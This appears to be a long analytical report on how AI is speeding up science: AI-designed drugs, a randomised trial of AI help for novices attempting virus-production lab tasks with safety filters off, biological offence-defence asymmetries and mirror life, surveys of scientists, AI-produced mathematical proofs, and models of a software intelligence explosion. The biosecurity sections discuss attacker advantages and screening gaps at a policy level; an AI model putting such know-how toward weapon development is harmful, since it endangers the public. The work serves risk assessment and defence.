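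The measured effect on research is much smaller. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies science policy, found in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures. This figure comes closer to measuring how much a field sped up than Hassabis's "billion years of PhD time", but the study was observational, and more productive laboratories may have adopted the tool sooner. The figure also counts structures, which are an early step towards a medicine.

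AI can now design proteins in addition to predicting their shapes. Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Such a protein may lead to a drug, but researchers must first test whether it is safe, reaches the right tissue and helps patients.

Some drugs designed with AI have reached that stage. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule against it, rentosertib. The company says it took 18 months to go from choosing the target to a candidate ready for formal safety studies. In a phase 2 trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and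 fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, so much of the difference could be due to chance.

A larger success came in December 2025, when the Japanese company Takeda reported good phase 3 results for zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Its designers relied heavily on physical simulation as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Neither drug skipped the usual phases of testing.

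Faster design would matter more if it also produced better candidates. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1 trials, which mainly test whether a drug is safe enough to continue. That is well above the usual rate. About 40% passed phase 2, usually the first real test of whether a drug works, and that rate is roughly normal. The sample was small, especially in phase 2, but the results suggest that AI had become better at designing safe molecules but not at choosing which biological targets they should act on.

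### If design took no time

Suppose that a new drug needs four years to find a target and design a molecule, two years of laboratory and animal tests, and ten years of human trials and approval. The ten years is the average that McKinsey's *Vaccine development and the two-hour marathon* gives for new drugs since 2000. The two years is the middle of the range of 18 to 30 months that *COVID-19 vaccines* gives for this stage of vaccine work, and the four years is an assumption. The bottleneck rule then gives:

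| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 years | 1 |
| Design takes no time | 12 years | 1.3 |
| Design and laboratory tests take no time | 10 years | 1.6 |
| Design takes no time and everything else takes half as long | 6 years | 2.7 |

If trials stay the same length, patients would still wait ten years for this drug, even with perfect AI designers. Amodei's tenfold speed-up for biology would require the whole project to take 19 months.

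The ten years is an average, though, and governments and companies could remove much of the waiting it includes. Moderna's vaccine took nine months to go from its first dose in a person to authorisation, partly because the infection was spreading so widely that a trial could quickly show whether the vaccine worked. A drug meant to prevent dementia might need years of follow-up, unless researchers found an early sign, such as a chemical in the blood, that reliably predicted the result.

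AI could also speed up drug development without shortening any single project. If twice as many candidates succeeded, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines. This seems more likely than shorter projects to produce a large gain in the next few years, and the gain should appear first in phase 2 results.

### Can AI help a novice do laboratory work?

The same knowledge could help someone make a biological weapon. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, notes that terrorist groups and individuals have tried biological attacks, with limited success because the work is difficult. If AI removed that difficulty, many more people might be able to do serious harm.

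AI systems already do well on written biology tests, but those tests do not show whether a person using AI could do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how a virus is produced. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters for biological questions switched off.

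Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Only nine people succeeded, so the result is very uncertain. It is compatible with AI reducing the chance of success to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplying it by 2.6.

The partial results are more informative. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant in the full group. In one basic task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis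 after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and those using AI thought the AI was less useful at the end than near the beginning. The models often gave wrong answers on the harder tasks.

These findings are reassuring about novices working alone with mid-2025 models. They are much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills the novices lacked, or about later models, which are considerably more capable. Conditions also differed from those of a real attempt. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which would be hard to obtain in secret, but participants could not ask another person for help.

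More recent judgements are less reassuring, though they rest on less direct evidence. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance on engineering pathogens, and that AI shortens work that used to take years. In August 2026 Anthropic warned that, without robust safeguards, AI able to do research by itself could help "bad actors" develop biological weapons. According to Axios, the company does not offer general access to protein design and other research biology in its most capable model. A company has reasons to advertise its model's abilities and to look responsible, but withholding a feature that customers want goes against its commercial interest, which makes the warning more credible.

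Steph Guerra, who led a study of these risks at the research organisation RAND, told Axios the same month that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

### Why attack and defence may not speed up equally

AI can help people design both pathogens and vaccines. But viruses copy themselves and spread on their own, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each person, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They draw on an August 2025 RAND paper by Casey Aveggio and colleagues about the offence-defence balance in biology, meaning whether the technology makes it easier to cause harm or to prevent it.

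Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises the five differences that the RAND paper identifies. Four of them favour an attacker:

- Speed: a pathogen spreads exponentially, while a vaccine goes through discovery, testing, approval and production.
- Cost: making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and emergency staff cost billions, year after year.
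- Choice: more than 1,500 pathogens are known to infect humans. An attacker needs one, and chooses the time and place.
- Failure: an attacker can fail and try again, while a single failure of defence could be catastrophic.

The fifth favours defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and the freedom to work openly. Turner warns that this advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and less centralised.

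Recorded COVID-19 infections rose from about 80,000 in March 2020 to over 100 million less than a year later, according to *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19*. If infections double every week, a defence that arrives four weeks sooner meets an outbreak one-sixteenth the size. Saving time is therefore extremely valuable to defenders, but using AI to design the vaccine would have saved only three days in 2020. The number of doses also grows only as fast as people can build and staff factories.

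The differences are not equally important, so a count of four to one does not settle which side has the advantage. Some are less one-sided than they look. An attacker who fails may be arrested, poisoned or short of money, and defenders do not have to prevent every outbreak if they can contain it early. It is also mildly encouraging that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen more than a hundred-thousandfold since 2001 without any visible rise in biological attacks. But attacks are so rare that there would probably have been no visible rise even if the danger had grown several times over.

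Attackers also face bottlenecks that better design does not remove, and the novice trial suggests that hands-on skill is one of them. AI may therefore do little at present to speed up either side's slowest steps. But an attacker needs to get through those steps only once, whereas defenders must make, test and deliver a product for millions of people. Anything that makes laboratory work easier for everyone, such as cheap robots or remote laboratories that accept orders from anyone, could therefore help attackers more, unless the owners check who their customers are. In software, by contrast, both attack and defence can run at the speed of the AI.

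### Defences that could reverse this

Defenders could avoid the slow process of design, testing and production after an attack by preparing beforehand. Turner lists air and surface disinfection and rapid tests among the defences that work against many pathogens at once. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines physical protection of this kind for attacks where medicine might come too late. A filter can remove particles from the air without anyone knowing which virus they contain, and a city can install it years in advance. Such measures use the defenders' main advantage, money, and also reduce colds and influenza.

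Other measures aim to stop a weapon from being made. Axios describes an August 2026 RAND plan whose nine measures would limit access to dangerous information and materials, detect misuse early and deter people from trying. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) includes watching for new outbreaks, tracing attacks to their source and checking orders before companies synthesise DNA.

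Checks on DNA orders are attractive because they hinder attackers and barely burden everyone else, but most of them compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms, and says this ability was well beyond the most advanced AI systems at the time of writing.

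Restricting information has greater drawbacks. Biologists have long shared their data openly, and AlphaFold was trained on a public collection of protein structures. Guerra proposes letting only legitimate scientists see the most easily misused data. Axios notes that such limits could slow research. Restricting only a small share of the data should keep the slowdown small, but someone has to decide which data to restrict before the danger is obvious.

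According to *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, Amodei also sees an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology, but thinks future technology might shift it in favour of defence. That would probably take deliberate effort, because companies can sell cancer drugs to patients who want them now, while few customers will pay for a defence against an attack that may never come. Chan and colleagues therefore urge governments to fund medical defences early, since physical and legal safeguards can take years to build.

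### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and asked that nobody make them (*Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, Adamala and colleagues, 2024). Such bacteria could cause disease and spread through soil, water and wildlife, and filters and screening would offer little protection against them.

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. Chemists can already make many mirror-image molecules, and some are promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Building a whole bacterium from mirror-image molecules would be a much larger step, which the scientists judged to be at least a decade away.

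The reversed molecules that make the drugs attractive are also the source of the danger. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so many of those defences might fail against mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that limit natural bacteria would probably have difficulty attacking them too. A mirror bacterium that found enough food could therefore spread widely and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Nobody has tested this, and testing it with a living mirror organism would create the hazard. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund the work unless strong evidence emerged that the danger was not real.

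When Szilard asked for secrecy in 1939, several countries already had the crucial result and feared a war. The mirror-life scientists published the reasons for their warning while the technology was still years away and no government or company was known to depend on it. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. A mirror bacterium would also be a poor weapon because it would threaten the survival of the state that used it, so there was less reason to fear a race to build one.

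The response so far has been fairly supportive. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where the limits should lie, and a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. A laboratory that ignored these recommendations might not be breaking any law.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about earlier steps. Banning finished mirror bacteria would have almost no effect on medicine today, but banning mirror-image molecules would stop useful drug research. Parts such as a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to make proteins, fall between the two. A mirror ribosome would make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a living mirror cell. The estimate of at least a decade was based on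 research continuing at roughly its present pace, so a large speed-up of biology would leave less time to decide which of these parts to allow.

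## Science and mathematics with AI: what has been measured

Many scientists now use AI every day, and in surveys they report saving hours each week, but the papers they had published by 2025 show little sign of faster research. Mathematics changed abruptly in autumn 2026, when AI systems produced apparent solutions to several famous problems within about two months.

### Seven hours a week

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) sampled about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and used automatic classifiers to identify the scientific work. They also listed more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein structures or the weather, and examined how often researchers cite them. Finally, they surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom said they used AI every day. On average, these scientists estimated that AI saved them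 almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week amounts to doing 47 hours' work in 40, a rise of about 17% in one person's research effort. If every researcher gained as much and nothing else held research back, the idea production function with l = 0.75 would imply that progress became about 13% faster at first, which is useful but far less than a tenfold speed-up.

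OpenAI's own study, released in November 2026, appears to show a much larger effect. According to UA.News' *Over two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT for ideas*, the 251 scientists in OpenAI's survey said they completed research tasks nearly twice as fast with ChatGPT. Both answers can be true if AI helps with only part of the week's work. If it saves seven hours by halving the time some tasks take, those tasks originally took 14 of the 47 hours, or 30%. By the bottleneck rule, doubling the speed of that 30% makes the whole week's work about 1.2 times faster, and doing that part instantly would make the whole only about 1.4 times faster.

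Google and OpenAI both sell the tools they studied. *AI in Science* has 18 authors, 15 of whom work for Google or Google DeepMind. Its survey drew scientists from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. OpenAI's study, which has not been peer reviewed, also analysed 580,000 messages from 1,819 researchers who had applied for free access to the company's models and were probably keener on AI than most. Al Bayan (2026), an Emirati newspaper that summarised a *Nature* article about the study, adds that software sorted the messages into categories without anyone checking the results. About half of the scientists surveyed expected AI to bring some discoveries forward by three to six years, which is a forecast by people who use the product rather than a measurement.

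Self-reports would matter less if there were good evidence from real laboratories. In 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data behind a 2024 paper that had seemed to provide some, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by a former MIT student, reported that 1,018 materials scientists at one company filed 39% more patents after the company gave them an AI tool. Other writers had repeated the figures before MIT's statement, and the figures still appear in articles such as Rockefeller University's *ChatGPT is Changing the Way We Do Science*.

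### Ideas waiting for a laboratory

About 44% of the scientists in Google's survey said that their main bottleneck had moved in the previous two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Peter Hall, 2026) reports that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

A backlog of untested ideas can grow quickly without any extra discoveries. If a laboratory has ten ideas a year and can test eight, its backlog grows by two a year. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still tests eight, and the backlog grows by 12 a year. The laboratory learns more only if it chooses better ideas to test. A reader's comment on Blekhman's essay suggests checking whether AI helps with that choice by including a few candidates that the AI ranked low in each round of experiments and comparing their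 success rate with that of the candidates it ranked high.

Checking AI's output takes up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Peter Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven-hour estimate does not already subtract checking time, someone who spends a quarter of the saving on checks gains a little over five hours.

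Scientists also use AI mostly for work that was not the main cause of delay. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites OpenAI data from June and July 2026 in which reading and learning made up more than 35% of scientists' ChatGPT requests and writing more than 30%. Research administration made up less than 2%, although some of the writing may have been grant applications. Approvals, contracts and waits for funding are among the slowest steps on Blekhman's list.

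Robots might clear part of the backlog. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University whose own automated laboratories are entirely virtual, told Peter Hall that only a limited range of physical experiments can be automated so far, mostly in chemistry. He said that work with animals is much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be too expensive for many researchers.

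### What scientists publish

If AI had greatly sped up research by 2025, scientists should have been publishing more results or better ones. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for both on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal publishes them. He used about the past 20 years of its records and the full text of some 70,000 papers.

The number of papers about AI more than quadrupled in recent years, while growth in most other fields sped up only slightly, if at all. Researchers who had posted papers before 2020 put their names on more papers each year, but this increase nearly disappeared when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, because teams had become larger. Mathematical papers contained no more theorems than before.

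Brand also tested whether researchers were using AI to catch mistakes. He had AI models review 4,800 proofs from papers posted in different years. The models did not have to be perfect reviewers, because if authors had removed the errors that such models can find, recent proofs should have contained fewer of them. The error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than in earlier years, and some of the errors were simple slips in algebra. Brand did not check the errors himself, so the exact rate is doubtful, but the comparison suggests that many mathematicians were not yet using AI to check their proofs.

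Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found similar continuity in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. About 1,070 of the 14,484 common words they tracked changed in frequency in ways that suggest AI helped with the writing. "Delve", for example, was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply. Most other trends, including paper length and the use of technical terms, continued much as before.

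These studies count things that are easy to count, and paper counts can overstate or understate progress. Blekhman points out that AI makes it easier to produce papers, but not knowledge. Quality could also improve while the number of papers stays steady, although Brand thinks this is unlikely because some researchers would surely have used the same tools to publish more. The bigger limitation is that most of the papers appeared before the strongest models of 2026 existed, and research takes time to reach publication.

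There is also some evidence that AI changes which questions scientists ask. Hao and colleagues found in *Nature* that scientists who use AI have more individual impact but collectively study a narrower range of topics. In Google's survey, scientists reported a shift towards safer questions.

Bekkerman and colleagues measured variety by comparing the technical terms in pairs of papers, and found no general narrowing. Variety was flat in mathematics and physics. It fell in computer science, but that decline began long before 2022. In health and the life sciences it appeared to fall faster after 2022, but not once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, such as those about licences and contributors, that had made papers look more alike than they were. The evidence does not yet show that AI has made science as a whole less varied, but Hao and colleagues could still be right about research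 that uses AI, since a narrowing there might be too small to show up across whole disciplines.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics research needs no animals, patients or reagents, so if thinking alone can speed up a field, mathematics should be among the first. In July 2025, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and the best AI system solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. By then Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. Errors in the first version may have lowered early scores, but they cannot explain most of the rise.

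On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s description of the October release as 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments precisely enough that a computer can check every step. OpenAI acknowledged that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors.

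Later that month, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of computer science papers depend. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of values for n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Known methods were already faster than trying all 2^n combinations, but the hypothesis holds that the worst-case time must still grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. OpenAI says its model found a method whose worst-case time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c above zero.

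Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found the argument on 16 October, OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day, and the company announced it on 26 October. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that hours after that announcement, Anthropic said one of its own models had reached a nearly identical proof, also on 16 October. The Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the written paper, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that even this limit is enough to disprove the hypothesis.

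The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and steered it towards a promising approach, but wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

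Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that some algebraic expressions are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the checks on these proofs.

| Result | What computers have checked | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for many of them | Results without a formal proof may contain errors |
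| Exponential time hypothesis is false | Both companies report a Lean proof | An independent review |
| Riemann hypothesis is true | Several independent checkers accept the proof | Understanding the argument |
| VP ≠ VNP | Three independent checkers accept Anthropic's proof | A full review by mathematicians |

In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the results on 3-SAT and VP ≠ VNP as claims.

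### How a proof can be certain before anyone understands it

The day after Alpöge's announcement, the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, certified that his proof was correct. Torres explains that their checks corresponded to four questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the announcement:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the Riemann hypothesis? It matched the definition already in Mathlib, so Alpöge had not proved an easier statement by mistake.
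2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and found no errors, according to unwire.hk (2026), a Hong Kong technology site.
3. Does it prove the theorem without hidden assumptions? Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.
4. Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? Other checkers, written independently, also accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

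Claude can make mistakes, but Lean checks each step of the proof by fixed logical rules, so it does not matter that an AI system wrote it. A very small doubt remains about whether several different checking programs could all contain a bug that makes them wrongly accept this proof.

The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis in ordinary mathematical language. A colleague posted it on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and within hours readers using AI had reported problems in it. Masullo considers it far from ready, according to thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof Alpöge announced was settled in a day even though it is much longer, while Masullo's still needs a great deal of expert reading.

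Some benefits of the Riemann result don't require anyone to understand the proof. Alpöge also proved a broader version of the hypothesis, which means that the many statements mathematicians had already shown to follow from that version are now proved too. Other benefits depend on understanding the proof's ideas. Hector Pasten, a number theorist, said that a correct and understood proof could serve as something like a Rosetta Stone between branches of mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects that distilling those ideas will take years. Alpöge thinks the proof will quickly become much simpler, and within two days another mathematician had posted a draft explanation of its methods.

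The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The prize was designed for proofs that people have to read, and its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### What mathematicians object to

Few of the complaints are about correctness. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the exponential time hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, said he would have preferred a human to disprove it, because a person can also explain how they thought about the problem. He considers that explanation often more valuable than the solution. He told AFP, in an interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, that researchers used to do both the solving and the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining, but that AI now seems likely to take over most of the solving.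 People would be left with the verifying and explaining, perhaps only until next year.

Other complaints concern who controls the work. Before announcing the 3-SAT result, OpenAI chose outside experts and gave them ten days to make the proof easier to read. A day before the announcement, a panel of mathematical advisers had recommended that companies avoid naming reviewers in advance, because doing so gives some researchers earlier access than others. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who are leading the independent review, said their involvement should not count as certification. They asked for all the raw data, and OpenAI agreed to publish it and to pay for a conference.

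Companies also decide when to announce a result, and they have commercial reasons to time it well. Alpöge found his proof on 15 November and, because Anthropic was about to list its shares, asked its chief executive whether he could announce it. Academics have accused AI companies of publishing first on problems that the academics were close to solving. Paturi worries more broadly that a few firms could end up choosing which problems get solved, because the models that produce proofs, unlike the published proofs, are not open to everyone.

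Even a correct result can make researchers' earlier work less useful. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, has about 50 papers that could become irrelevant or need another look if the exponential time hypothesis is false, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Such papers typically show that a problem is hard if the hypothesis holds. If it is false, the proofs remain valid but don't establish that the problem is hard. Paturi doubts that the research built around the hypothesis will simply disappear.

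People had some warning, because benchmark scores had been rising for more than a year and the last Tier 4 problem was solved in September. Yet a week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected one around 2035, according to a post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that thezvi quotes. The nine-year gap measures the forecasters' error, not the speed-up due to AI, because they had presumably already allowed for some help from AI.

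### Cheap checks and expensive ones

The contrast between mathematics and biology depends largely on how hard it is to check an answer. A computer can check a formal proof in hours or days, and developers can check millions of attempts while they train a model. But biologists have to make a predicted protein in a laboratory and test it in living cells. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* therefore warns that the skill needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming.

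Easy checking is only part of the explanation, because Lean existed for years before AI systems could use it to prove anything important. The systems also had to become good at finding arguments. But in a field where tests are slow, an equally capable system would produce a longer list of promising but untested ideas, like the backlog that scientists describe in Google's survey.

AI clearly made individual projects on the famous problems of autumn 2026 much faster, but the speed-up of mathematics as a field is much harder to estimate. Companies publicise the problems their models solve, so the sample is unrepresentative, and famous problems are a small part of what mathematicians do. There is also a growing backlog of results that people have yet to understand. Progress in mathematics has suddenly become much faster if it means knowing which statements are true, but the gain so far is smaller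 if it means people understanding why they are true.

### Could AI slow science down?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also argue that societies will adopt AI slowly, suggest in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that AI might slow scientific progress. Scientists publish far more papers than they used to, yet by many measures science does not advance any faster. If progress is not limited by a shortage of papers, a tool that mostly helps people write more of them will not speed it up. It could even slow progress, because researchers have limited attention and important work becomes harder to find among thousands of new papers. AI also makes it easy for researchers to use methods they do not understand, which spreads errors.

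Their most interesting concern is that scientists with accurate AI predictions may feel less need to look for the right theory. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the movements of the planets quite well by adding more circles to their model. A powerful prediction tool might have let them go on improving a mistaken theory for longer.

The evidence for a slowdown is weak. Bekkerman and colleagues found no general decline in the paper features they measured, but could not measure whether the papers were correct or important. The rising error rate that Brand reports fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better, but he doesn't blame AI for it. Their argument is therefore best treated as an explanation of how AI could increase output without increasing knowledge. The growing backlogs and the hours spent on checking make that explanation plausible for experimental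 fields.

Andy Hall, in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research*, argues the opposite, drawing on his own work as a political economist at Stanford. He asked Claude to repeat his 2020 study of postal voting in three American states and extend it to later elections. Claude reproduced all twelve main figures, collected the new data, ran the analysis and drafted a paper in under an hour. The original study had taken several months. A doctoral student then compared Claude's work with a version done by hand and found some mistakes, though the collected data matched almost perfectly.

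This is strong evidence that AI can enormously speed up this kind of work. But Claude started from a finished study with a known question and method, and the hour does not include the student's audit. Hall's tenfold figure for research in general is an impression, and OpenAI funded the series in which he published it, though the publisher kept editorial control. Hall says the aim should be a hundred times as much knowledge, not a hundred times as many papers, and he worries that faster research will leave less time for reflection and outside criticism. His laboratory has hired more people since it began using AI, because somebody has to choose the questions and judge the answers.

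The lack of acceleration may be temporary. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains appeared about a decade later, after companies had reorganised their work around computers. Blekhman expects science to follow the same path, possibly more slowly, and thinks universities and funders could shorten the delay. He argues that deciding on a grant within four weeks could save years.

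## AI research done by AI: whether the speed-up feeds itself

Like mathematics, AI research happens mostly on computers and often produces results that researchers can check quickly. It also produces systems that can do research, so better systems add research effort, which leads to still better systems. Earlier technologies had feedback loops too, as when engineers used computer chips to design better chips, but people still did most of the thinking.

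Chan and colleagues ask whether this loop could cause an intelligence explosion through better software, without more chips. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips depend on factories that take years to build.

The AI workforce could be very large. By one estimate, OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research problems, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, while leading AI companies employ thousands today. The 20 million figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. It also assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power than current ones.

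### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues use a version of the idea production function:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^l

A is now the quality of AI software and E is the research effort that goes into improving it. As before, b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find and l describes how far extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. The condition follows in three steps:

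1. Replacing E with kA gives dA/dt = c × A^(1 + l − b), where c = k^l.
2. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality, c × A^(l − b).
3. This growth rate rises as A rises if l is larger than b, or in other words if r = l/b is above 1.

If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving but the growth rate falls.

To see how fast progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues take average values of l = 1.40 and b = 1.01 from three areas of AI research:

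1. The difference, l − b, is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
2. Progress becomes ten times faster after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings.
3. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

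By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The speed-up would reach tenfold only at the end. At today's pace, nine doublings would take about 40 months, so software progress over the whole period would average about 2.4 times today's pace.

The result changes completely with l = 0.7 and b = 1.0, which are also plausible values. Each doubling then takes 23% longer than the last:

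| | l = 1.40, b = 1.01 | l = 0.7, b = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 76% | 123% |
| Time for nine doublings | about 17 months | about 9 years |
| Pace afterwards, compared with today's | more than ten times as fast | less than a sixth as fast |

An l of 1.40 is unusually high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped each other more than they duplicated each other's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) both assume that l is at most 1. If l and b were each half as large as in the 17-month calculation, r would still be 1.39, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. This is because r determines only whether progress accelerates, and how quickly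 it does so depends on the gap between l and b.

### Estimates of r

When progress and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of progress divided by the growth rate of effort. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5 for computer chips, where density doubled 21.5 times while research effort doubled just over four times. Forethought's figures for the economy as a whole imply an r of about 0.3. AI software seems to lie in between, close to the critical value of 1.

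*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three areas of AI. Tadepalli lists other estimates, including one for chess programs by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho and one from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates progress with a fixed supply of computing power.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
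|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | a third area of AI | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Forethought | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | cost of running and training AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% credible intervals. The interval for language models, the most relevant area, lies entirely above 1, but the other two include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for experiments.

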